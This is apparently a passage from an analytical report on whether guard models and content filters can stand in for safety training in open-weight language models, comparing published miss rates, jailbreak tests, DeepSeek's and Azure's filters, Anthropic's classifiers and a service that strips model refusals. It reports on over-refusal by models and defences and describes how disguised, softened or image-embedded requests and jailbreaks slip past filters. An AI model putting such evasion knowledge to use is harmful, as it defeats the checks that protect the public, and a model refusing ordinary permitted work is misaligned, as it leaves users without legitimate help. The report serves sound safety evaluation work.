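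In the older design, the developer trains a classifier on examples that people have labelled under a fixed policy. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard use this design. According to *Qwen3Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, the model checks the prompt if that is all it receives, and checks the response if it also receives the assistant's answer. The model covers 119 languages and labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The lists of harms vary greatly between developers. Google's ShieldGemma has four categories, Llama Guard has 14 and a guard model from Nvidia has 23, including malware, fraud and "unauthorized advice".

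This kind of classifier is fast and cheap to run, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that it is never given the policy itself. It learns the boundary from the examples, so a host must collect new examples and retrain it to move that boundary.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has the newer design, in which the model receives its policy at run time. It applies the policy to the text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A host could write a biology or cyber policy to cover the gaps shown in the table above. The policy can also include exceptions. The policy that the testing company Artificial Analysis wrote for its own comparison separates requests for harmful help from harmless mentions of the same subject, and gives examples of each. For instance, it counts a question about how to protect children from online predators as safe.

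OpenAI says that this flexible approach can still be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Its own services combine both designs. In areas such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier picks out anything that might be relevant, and a reasoning model then examines it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. A host that sells cheap access to someone else's model has less room in its prices to cover that extra computing.

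### How much guard models catch

Guard models can make two kinds of error, so testers need at least two numbers to describe them:

recall = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items

false positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Many studies also report precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts, 43,393 of them labelled unsafe. Recall, the share of unsafe texts that a model flagged, ranged from 16% to 84%. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the study's recall, precision and sample counts.

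| Guard model | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, blocking "controversial" | 84% | 69% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (Nvidia) | 77% | 75% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 74% | 73% | 33% |
| Qwen Guard, allowing "controversial" | 47% | 89% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 82% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 79% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 25% | 81% | 7% |

Qwen Guard appears twice because its result depends heavily on whether the host blocks texts that the model labels "controversial". It has the highest recall of all 14 if the host blocks them, but drops to tenth place if the host lets them through. Harsh and colleagues prefer the stricter setting because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. But that setting flags nearly half of the harmless texts in the benchmark, which few hosts could accept. At a false positive rate of 7%, Qwen Guard catches 47% of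 the harmful texts and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%, which is a fairer comparison than using Qwen Guard's 84% recall at the stricter setting.

The benchmark is also a better test of toxicity detection than of protection against misuse. About 85% of the texts, including every harmless one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of toxic and harmless writing, and were labeled safe or unsafe using an automatic score. A text scoring 0.51 counted as unsafe and one scoring 0.49 as safe, so some of the "errors" are disagreements with another classifier about borderline cases. Harsh and colleagues also left out cybercrime, terrorism and weapons, which they class as security risks. The gpt-oss-safeguard result should carry the least weight because it depends on the policy the model receives. A policy about dangerous requests could explain why the model caught only 9% of profanity.

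On average, the 14 models caught 78% of texts about suicide and self-harm but only 43% of threats. Llama Guard missed 19% of harmful texts in the explicit categories and 83% in the implicit ones, which Harsh and colleagues take as a sign that it relies on keywords. Meta may also not have designed it to flag swearing and insults. The correlation between a model's size and its recall was weak (0.21) and not statistically significant.

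Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses material closer to what a host would see. It is a 2026 comparison made in partnership with Nvidia, several of whose guard models are in it, although Artificial Analysis says it ran the analysis independently. Each guard model classified 7,232 prompts from three public sets. The largest, ToxicChat, consists of real messages to a public chatbot, and the smallest, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Artificial Analysis ranks the models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

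F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It found no single best guardrail, because some models caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. It recommends high recall for uses such as medical tools and child safety, and few false positives for consumer chat. A host that uses one default setting for both kinds of customer will not serve either very well.

Only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, while 55% of the texts in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues are unsafe. When harmful requests are rarer, a larger share of a guard model's blocks are mistakes. Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that 1 request in 100 is harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, it would block 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones. About 85% of its blocks would be mistakes, even though it would classify about 95%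 of all requests correctly.

### Public prompts and new ones

Guard models, like the models they protect, may have been trained on the public prompts that testers use. This contamination makes a guard model's recall higher in tests than on a live service, where people write their own requests. It may be one reason the five best models in the study by Harsh and colleagues caught at least 99% of the HarmBench prompts.

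Young (2025) tested for this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* by giving ten guard models 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as business or research. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Harmless prompts allowed |
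|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

The public set includes about 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten, so the two accuracy figures are not quite comparable. Counting only the harmful prompts hardly changes the result. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those in the public set and between 29% and 36% of those in the new set.

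Contamination is one explanation for the drop, though Young says he cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ in avoiding openly harmful wording, so a guard model might do badly on them even if it had never seen a public test. It is also debatable whether a guard model should block some of them. One example in the paper asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), which a company's security trainer might well ask. Young wrote the new prompts for the study, presumably expecting them to be difficult, and with only 145 of them the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but 57 points is too large for these problems to explain entirely.

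Young recommends judging guard models by how little their performance drops on new prompts, which would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B. This seems a poor rule because 135 of the 145 new prompts count as harmful, and a model that flags prompts freely will do relatively well on them. Both models blocked about a third of the harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B did about as well on the new prompts, within the margin of error, while allowing 88% of the harmless ones. A host choosing from this table would do better with that model, even though its performance dropped 38 points on new prompts.

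Two of the guard models also answered the harmful prompt instead of classifying it, in 11% and 14% of their responses. A host would not normally show a guard model's output to users, so the more likely problem is that the host's software cannot interpret the output as a verdict. The host has to decide in advance whether to block or allow in that case.

None of these three studies tested the filters that Microsoft and AWS run on their own platforms. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, and Artificial Analysis included only one, OpenAI's moderation service. AWS advertises that Bedrock Guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content, but that is a best case, not the typical rate a customer needs to know. An application builder has to measure how much a host's filter catches on the application's own traffic, using unpublished prompts.

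## What a guardrail would have to do to replace safety training

Whether a guardrail can replace safety training depends on how often a weakly trained model behind the guardrail gives harmful answers, compared with a well-trained model given the same requests. The guard model's miss rate alone is not enough to judge this, because it doesn't measure how often the well-trained model would give harmful answers.

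### Three strengths of substitution

Substitution on plain requests means that the guarded service gives harmful answers to undisguised harmful requests no more often than the well-trained model does. Substitution under attack means that this still holds when people use adaptive attacks. Full substitution also requires the guarded service to refuse or block no more legitimate requests than the well-trained model refuses.

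All three depend on which trained model is the reference. Gemma-2-9B, for example, gave almost no harmful answers to plain requests, but jailbreaks worked on it about as often as on DeepSeek-R1. A guardrail on R1 would have to stop nearly every harmful answer to match Gemma on plain requests, but could match it under those jailbreaks while blocking almost nothing. Claiming that a guardrail can replace safety training under attack therefore means little unless the reference model's training makes it resistant to attack.

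### The argument for substitution

The case that a guardrail can do the work of training rests on four premises:

1. All use of the model passes through the guardrail.
2. The guardrail checks every channel that can carry harmful content, including images, files and tool calls.
3. Harm is recognisable in what the guardrail checks, even when an attacker is trying to hide it.
4. The guardrail blocks no more legitimate use than safety training would.

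If all four conditions hold, it makes no difference to the user or the public whether a refusal comes from the model's weights or the host's server. A guardrail has to do less to replace safety training on plain requests, because nobody is hiding the harm and over-blocking doesn't count against the guardrail.

The premise about use is false for an open-weight model as a whole, since anyone can run a copy elsewhere. It can be true of one host's service, but only if the host guards every route to the model. The premise about channels is harder for a guardrail to meet than for training, because a model receives everything it responds to, while a guardrail may receive only part of it, such as the latest message.

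A guardrail and a trained model both have to recognise a request as harmful before they can refuse it, and both can get this wrong. A guardrail therefore only needs to be as good as the training it replaces. The limit on over-blocking rules out a guardrail that looks safe only because it refuses nearly everything. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one set of tests on Google's Gemini models, the defence with the best safety score led to the refusal of 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

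### How low the miss rate must be

Residual risk is the harm still possible when every safeguard is working as designed. A simple measure of it is the share of harmful requests that still receive a harmful answer through the service:

delivered harm = *c* × *m*

Here *c* is the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests, and *m* is the share of those harmful answers that the guardrail misses. If the host checks both requests and responses, *m* is the share that gets past both checks.

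NIST reported that, under a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of harmful requests and the American reference models answered 8%. If a guardrail missed 5% of these answers, harmful answers would still reach the user for 4.7% of harmful requests to the DeepSeek model and 0.4% of those to the American models.

The 4.7% is better than the 8% from the trained model with no guardrail. The weak model does at least as well as that 8% if its guardrail misses no more than 8 ÷ 94, or about 8.5%. To match the trained model behind a guardrail that misses 5%, the weak model would need one that misses about 0.4%, roughly a twelfth as much. The 8.5% threshold is the right one for judging whether a guardrail can replace training. On this arithmetic, training is still clearly worth having once a host has a guardrail, as the 0.4% threshold shows.

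If filters on the American services had stopped half of the harmful answers, the models' own rate would be 16%, not 8%. The weak model could then match that rate with a guardrail that missed 17% of its harmful answers. Multiplying 8% by 5% would, in that case, apply a guardrail to a figure that already includes one.

An adaptive attack can raise both *c* and *m*. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of seven jailbreak defences, recommends testing the complete service, because testing each layer alone does not measure how robust the layers are together.

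### When the model and the guardrail miss the same requests

The formula requires the guardrail's miss rate on the answers that the model would actually give. Published miss rates are averages over all harmful requests, so using one here assumes that the model and the guardrail fail independently. Engineers made the same mistake with multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson found that the failures were not independent, in work that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a paper on safety checks for AI agents, cites.

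Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, the trained model answers 8 and the guardrail misses 5. If the errors are independent, 0.4 harmful answers get through on average. If the model answers all five requests that the guardrail misses, five get through, as many as if the model answered all 100. Overlap therefore makes it easier for a guarded weak model to match a guarded trained one, but only because the guardrail reduces the trained model's rate from 8% to 5% instead of to 0.4%.

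Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much the failures overlap. The experiment used 647 harmful requests, each written in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. The guard models flagged the fewest requests in the version that Gemma answered most often, which is the opposite of what a second safeguard should do. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones.

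The table covers the direct versions. Among these, Gemma's 11% compliance rate is closest to the 8% in the illustration. The table's last two columns are calculated from Karne's rounded figures.

| Guard model | Missed, all requests | Missed, requests Gemma answered | Answered and missed, if errors were independent | Answered and missed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 65% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
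| Qwen3Guard | 11% | 31% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 27% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26% | 61% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

Multiplying the averages would understate what gets through by a factor of two to three. Training still helps, because Gemma's refusals cut what gets through by a factor of three to four compared with a model that answered everything (the first column of figures). If the errors had been independent, the refusals would have cut it by a factor of nine.

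The same data give a rough idea of whether current guard models could meet the 8.5% threshold for a model that answers everything. Three of the four missed 6% or less of blunt requests. The best missed 11% of direct requests and 41% of indirect ones. Without a jailbreak involved, guard models therefore look able to replace safety training when people state the harm outright, but they fail when people phrase it more softly.

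These guard models checked only requests, so a host that also checks responses might do better. Karne also set each one to flag just 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, which is stricter than many hosts would need. But even when set to flag 10%, the guard models on average let through more than a third of the requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when softened. With total false alarms held at 1%, no pair of monitors that blocked a request when either one flagged it did better than the best single monitor.

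Some of this weakness comes from how developers train guard models, and they can correct it. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness, the model caught 89% of the requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. The resulting miss rate of 11% is much closer to the threshold.

### Which safeguard produced the refusal

A test of a guarded service usually reports only the total effect of the guardrail and the model, so a reader can easily credit the guardrail with refusals that came from the model. Zhang and colleagues separated the two. When their guardrail blocked a request, it returned a fixed message and the model never received the request. Counting those messages gave the guardrail's blocks, and a judge model counted the model's own refusals among the rest. The guardrail's share is then

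share = blocks ÷ (blocks + the model's own refusals)

WildGuard was tested in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, with 100 harmful prompts for each combination of model and attack. The guard and the models stayed the same, but the results depended on what WildGuard was given to check.

| What WildGuard received | Blocks per 100 prompts | Model's own refusals | Guardrail's share |
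|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the harmful text inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% result cannot occur on a live service, because an attacker sends the host only the disguised version of a request. It can occur in research, where the test data contain both the plain and disguised versions and the software may pass the wrong one to the guardrail. Zhang and colleagues looked for this error in other researchers' released code. They found several programs whose structure would allow it, but no other published result that the error had inflated.

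The result for the plain request alone would badly mislead a host choosing a guardrail for a weakly trained model. With the plain request, only 1% of prompts led to a harmful answer, well below the 8.5% threshold. With the disguised request, 25% to 48% did, compared with 39% to 60% for the same models with no guardrail. Dividing the guarded rates by the unguarded ones gives a miss rate of 61% to 84% on answers that would have been harmful.

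Even the 41–45% share partly reflects the model's training. In that setting, the model refused more requests than the guardrail blocked. If the host replaced this model with one that had no safety training, it would lose the 34 to 44 refusals and keep only the 28 to 30 blocks, so as many as 72 of 100 harmful requests could receive an answer. The share may also overstate the guardrail's contribution, because the guardrail acts first and gets credit for requests the model would also have refused.

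The tests with text inside an image show why a model's training matters when a guardrail misses harmful requests. InternVL3-8B refused 91 of 100 requests by itself behind a text-only guard model that blocked nothing, so the service still looked well guarded. Pixtral-12B, which answers most of these requests, gave harmful answers to about 60% with or without a text-only guard model. Zhang and colleagues point out that they measured whether the guardrail or the model produced the refusals, not how well a guardrail works overall. A service can be safe even if its guardrail contributes nothing, but a weakly trained model depends on the guardrail for nearly all its protection.

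### A host that removes refusals on purpose

Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, is a hard test of the definition because it deliberately removes a model's refusals and sells a configurable policy layer alongside it. The company launched a version of GLM-5.3 without the refusals at the end of August 2026 (Gizmodo, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*) and had added a cheaper version by late October (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*).

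The company's argument is much like the case for replacing safety training with guardrails. According to *LLM Guardrails*, a page on its website, the aim is to make refusals "precise, explicit, reviewable" and to treat approved work differently from abuse. Its co-founder wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. A trained model usually cannot tell a security team from a criminal, while a policy layer can apply one rule to a project that a customer has approved and another to everyone else. Gizmodo describes complaints that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. A policy layer could well block fewer legitimate requests than safety training does.

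But much of the service's use does not have to go through an enforced policy. The company's *Policy endpoints* documentation describes two routes to the model. One is open to every account and applies no policy unless the customer attaches one. The other enforces a policy and requires a paid plan. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, so some limits do not depend on the customer.

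The company's *Uncensored LLM API Platform* page lists 3 refusals in 100 harmful prompts for an earlier model. If the other 97 all received harmful answers, a guardrail could miss at most about 8.2% of them to match the 8% in the illustration. The miss rate is 100% for requests that have no policy attached and fall outside the subjects the company always blocks.

On the paid route, customers can write rules that look for listed words, check a set of moderation categories or remove personal data. According to *Policy Gateway*, the documentation for this layer, the category check runs on only two of the three request formats. Word lists are a weak defence when people avoid explicit wording. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a set of hand-written rules for agents' actions missed 52.9% of what it should have blocked, though this only roughly indicates how a customer's word list would perform.

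Customers can also run a policy in a "shadow" mode that records violations without blocking them, or enforce it on only a percentage of requests. At 50% enforcement, a guardrail that normally misses 5% of harmful requests would miss 52.5%, and a model that complies with 97% of harmful requests would deliver harmful answers to about 51% of them. Another setting temporarily suspends blocking when refusals exceed a chosen level. This helps when a badly written rule blocks ordinary users, but refusals can also rise because more people are making harmful requests.

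These are reasonable features for a business that wants to try out a rule before enforcing it. They suit a layer meant to protect the customer from its own users, but they give the public little protection from the customer. The company's *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* page shows a policy approving a request for code to exploit a known flaw "for our red team" (a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses). A criminal could type the same sentence, so the policy works only if the customer is honest about who is asking and why.

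Removing GLM-5.3's refusals probably made more difference to plain harmful requests than to jailbreak attempts. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in tests at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. The guardrail therefore has little lost protection to replace against jailbreaks, but on the unguarded route it does not replace even the refusals of plain requests. Better classifiers would not fix that. The hosting company would have to close the unguarded route and set a minimum policy that customers could not weaken. The guardrail's miss rate would determine whether it was good enough only after those changes.

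## Published results with guardrails on and off

The most direct way to measure what a guardrail adds is to send the same requests to the same model with the guardrail on and off. In published tests of this kind, guardrails stopped anywhere from almost none to about 95% of harmful answers. They did best against fixed collections of jailbreaks and on subjects their makers built them to cover. Few of the tests involved attackers who could change their approach after being blocked.

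### DeepSeek's filter on R1 and V3

DeepSeek published the most relevant comparison in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on training the model. The company tested R1 and V3 with and without the "risk control system" used in its official service. Both models have open weights and fairly weak safety training, so DeepSeek was in much the same position as any other host that serves them.

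After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often come up in conversations about safety and ethics. If a word matches, the system sends the question and answer to V3 with a written policy, and V3 then decides whether the service withdraws the answer. The policy's eleven rules cover weapons, drugs, cybercrime, self-harm and many other topics, including predictions of earthquakes and stock market crashes. Under the first rule, V3 checks whether the user has manipulated the model into an unsafe answer.

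This design saves money because most messages never reach the reviewing model, but it also means V3 never reviews a harmful request that contains none of the listed words. The system acts on finished answers, so users may read part of a streamed answer before the service withdraws it.

DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions in total. GPT-4o labelled each answer as unsafe, safe or rejected, and in a sample its labels matched human ones more than 95% of the time. To test jailbreaks, DeepSeek randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are stock texts meant to make a model comply with any question. Each miss rate in the table is the rate with the filter on divided by the rate with it off.

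| Model | Questions | Unsafe answers, filter off | Unsafe answers, filter on | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plain | 25.2% | 8.5% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | With jailbreak templates | 85.9% | 4.3% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Plain | 17.6% | 5.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | With jailbreak templates | 36.4% | 2.3% | 6% |

On these questions, R1 behind its filter did at least as well as several models with more safety training. With the jailbreak templates, OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe answers 12.1% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.2% and GPT-4o 30.4%, compared with 4.3% for filtered R1. On plain questions, R1's unsafe rate of 8.5% was close to o1's 9.0% and Claude's 10.7%. DeepSeek treats the figures for closed models as including any filters their developers run, so the comparisons are between whole services. These comparisons are the best published evidence that a host's filter can make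 up for weak training, although the filtered R1 also rejected far more questions than Claude did.

However, the test favored DeepSeek, which wrote the questions, the filter and the filter's policy. The policy's subjects overlap heavily with the test's, and DeepSeek's competitors had not tuned their services to the same list of harms. Also, nobody revised an attack after the filter blocked it.

### Why the filter caught more jailbreaks than plain questions

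With the filter on, R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts half as often as to plain questions, even though people write jailbreaks to get past safeguards. The filter let through a third of the unsafe answers to plain questions but only a twentieth of those to jailbreak prompts.

The templates probably triggered the filter because they add a lot of text to a question, and some of that text is likely to match the keyword list, which sends the exchange to V3 for review. A plain question about a colleague's nationality might match nothing. This is an inference, because DeepSeek does not report how many exchanges reached that review.

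V3's results show that the filter did more than block familiar templates. With the filter off, 54.7% of V3's answers to jailbreak prompts were safe, compared with 51.2% with it on. Blocking the templates on sight would have removed the safe answers along with the unsafe ones, so the second step seems to have judged the answers themselves. Jailbroken answers may also have been more blatant than the unsafe answers to plain questions, many of which concerned prejudice or dubious ethics. On plain questions, the filter missed 23% of R1's unsafe answers about illegal activity and 46% of those about discrimination. DeepSeek also changed GPT-4o's grading instructions for the jailbreak test, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

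V3 produced unsafe answers to more than a third of the jailbreak prompts, but as a reviewer it helped to catch about 94% of those answers. A model reviewing a finished exchange can apparently recognise harm that a jailbreak would have led it to produce. Hosts may therefore not need a reviewing model with strong safety training. However, the jailbreak templates targeted the answering model, and an attacker who knew about the reviewer would try to deceive both.

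The 95% reduction therefore applies to a fixed list of attacks. An attacker who avoids the keywords gets past the whole system, and the results on plain questions suggest that avoiding them may not be hard. Another reason for caution is that the jailbreaks FAR.AI later ran through DeepSeek's own API worked on V4-Pro almost every time.

### HarmBench and other languages

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench with and without the filter. The safety score is the percentage of requests that did not lead to a harmful answer, and a blocked request counted as safe. With the filter on, the score rose from 35.0 to 89.3 for R1 and from 67.0 to 96.0 for V3.

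R1's score of 35.0 implies harmful answers to 65% of requests, more than twice the 30% that Marjanović and colleagues found with HarmBench requests. The two tests used different judges, and DeepSeek chose GPT-4o after finding a smaller judge unreliable. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score mainly to copyright, because the model readily wrote out song lyrics on request. None of the filter's eleven rules mentions copyright, although one requires answers to comply with local law. It is therefore unclear why the filter raised the score by 54 points if copyright was the main weakness.

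On HarmBench, R1's safety score without the filter rose from 35.0 to 58.0 when DeepSeek hid the model's written-out reasoning and scored only the final answer. This means that for roughly 23 requests in 100, the harmful material was only in the reasoning. With the filter on, the gap shrank to 7 points. A host that displays a model's reasoning without checking it, as can happen on Bedrock, would lose this protection.

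*DeepSeek-R1* also reports R1's average score on six public benchmarks, which rises from 85.9 to 95.0 with the filter. All of the increase comes from HarmBench. DeepSeek used a single score for each of the other five benchmarks in both averages, so the increase is not evidence that the filter helped on the subjects those five cover.

Another test used 9,330 questions across 50 languages. With the filter on, R1's safety score rose from 74.2% to 85.9% and V3's from 75.3% to 86.5%, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The filter thus worked beyond Chinese and English, even though its first step is a keyword list. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer and four for a rejection. A service that refused every question would have scored 80%, compared with R1's 74.2% without the filter.

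DeepSeek advises anyone who builds a service on R1 to run a similar system. That is sensible on this evidence, but DeepSeek is also in effect admitting that the published weights lack much of the protection its own customers get.

### R1 on Microsoft's platform

AppSOC, a security vendor now called PointGuard AI, tested R1 on Microsoft's Azure cloud with the platform's content filters on and off. This setup is closer to what an ordinary customer gets, because Microsoft did not build the model or make the filters for it. AppSOC's *DeepSeek with & without Azure Guardrails* notes that the hosted model produced similar results to copies downloaded from DeepSeek.

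| Test | Failures, filters off | Failures, filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| Toxic language | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Leaks of training data | 32.7% | 10.0% |
| Prompt injection (planted instructions that divert the model) | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| Malware | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Computer viruses | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The pattern fits the design of Microsoft's filters. Failures fell steeply for toxic language and jailbreaks, which the default filters cover, but R1 still wrote malicious code almost every time, and the filters have no category for that. For a host that serves a model with weak safety training, the last two rows matter more than the first, because a person can get malware without a jailbreak if the model complies with the request and the filter doesn't screen for it.

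There is little reason to trust the exact percentages, because the company publishes no sample sizes. Scores of 93.3%, 93.8% and 96.7% could come from tests with as few as 15, 16 and 30 prompts. With so few prompts, the small improvement on malware would be meaningless. PointGuard AI also reports that the filters reduced hallucinations (made-up statements) from 50.4% to zero. None of Microsoft's default filters checks whether an answer is true, so probably either something else changed between the two runs or blocked answers counted as passes.

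The overall risk score fell only from 8.4 out of 10 without filters to 8.3 with them, even though jailbreak failures fell by 87%. The score must therefore depend mostly on other things, and a customer would learn more from the separate categories. PointGuard concludes that businesses should not use R1 on Azure for anything sensitive, and recommends its own products in the same article.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the guard model WildGuard did much worse than DeepSeek's filter, missing 61% to 84% of the harmful answers to disguised requests. WildGuard checked only the request, whereas DeepSeek's filter checked the request and the answer together. This may explain part of the difference, since disguising a request's purpose does not necessarily hide the harm in the answer.

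### Strong classifiers in front of a trained model

Anthropic has published the most thorough tests of classifiers, but its models are closed and already well trained for safety. The results show how good a guardrail can be when its maker spends heavily on one subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. A language model without safety training then generates thousands of example questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and reword these examples, add known styles of jailbreak, and train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier rescores the answer after every token and can stop it midway.

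Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on requests about chemical weapons. The test set included 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques withheld from the classifiers' training. Claude alone gave harmful answers to 86% of these attempts, and the classifiers cut the rate to less than 5%, or 4.4% according to a later article by Anthropic. That is a miss rate of about 5%, the same as for DeepSeek's much simpler filter on R1, but the figures are not equivalent because DeepSeek does not say whether the templates were new to its filter. Sharma and colleagues also chose the classifiers' blocking thresholds partly by their results on the jailbreak dataset, which may have made the 4.4% a little lower than it would be elsewhere.

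The researchers had removed every prompt that failed on a version of the model without safety training, so that version would have answered nearly all of the prompts they kept. With the classifiers off, 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude, so its own training stopped about 14%. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest.

A second experiment compares the layers more directly. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier version of the system, and ran them on different configurations.

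| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| With the input classifier added | 2% |
| With both classifiers added | 0.5% |

Here too, the classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than safety training did. The table doesn't include results for both classifiers protecting a model with no safety training, the configuration that matters most for open-weight models. If the classifiers missed the same share of that model's harmful answers, about 0.6% of attacks would succeed, compared with 0.5% for the trained model, so safety training would add almost nothing to the classifiers' protection.

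That conclusion holds only for this kind of prompt. The people who wrote the prompts knew about the classifiers and often made their requests look innocent, sometimes to the point of changing the question. This is probably why even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. Refusal training has little effect when a request looks harmless and much more when the request is undisguised, as the gap between Gemma and R1 on HarmBench illustrates.

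Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the earlier version, offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions, and paid out $95,000 in all. The researchers estimate that about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. That version would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to sell, but the improved classifiers behind the 4.4% figure increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

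One report seemed to succeed completely until the researchers found that a faulty service had kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have exposed this fault.

### The second generation of classifiers

Further attacks on the first generation exposed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. Some attackers arranged their requests so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer in the context of the prompt. Their final system first checks all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing). The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

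The researchers count serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They do not report how often the same attacks succeed with the system on and off. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the older rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts, so the improvement is likely but not certain. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, no jailbreak worked on all eight questions. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that did not affect users.

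Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Attacks that get past classifiers can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% when it followed the instructions in one such attack, and to 49% with another. A guardrail can therefore reduce harm even when it fails, if the disguise needed to get past it makes the answer less accurate.

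Hosts of open-weight models could use much of this design. A probe reads the model's activations, which anyone running the weights can access. It adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. The expensive parts are the training examples and the months of paid attacks, and both must cover each subject the host wants to block. Anthropic's figures are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well similar classifiers would handle fraud or harassment.

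### One model with and without safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to approved partners. Anthropic said at the launch that when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 normally answers instead. In September the company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same two forms, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

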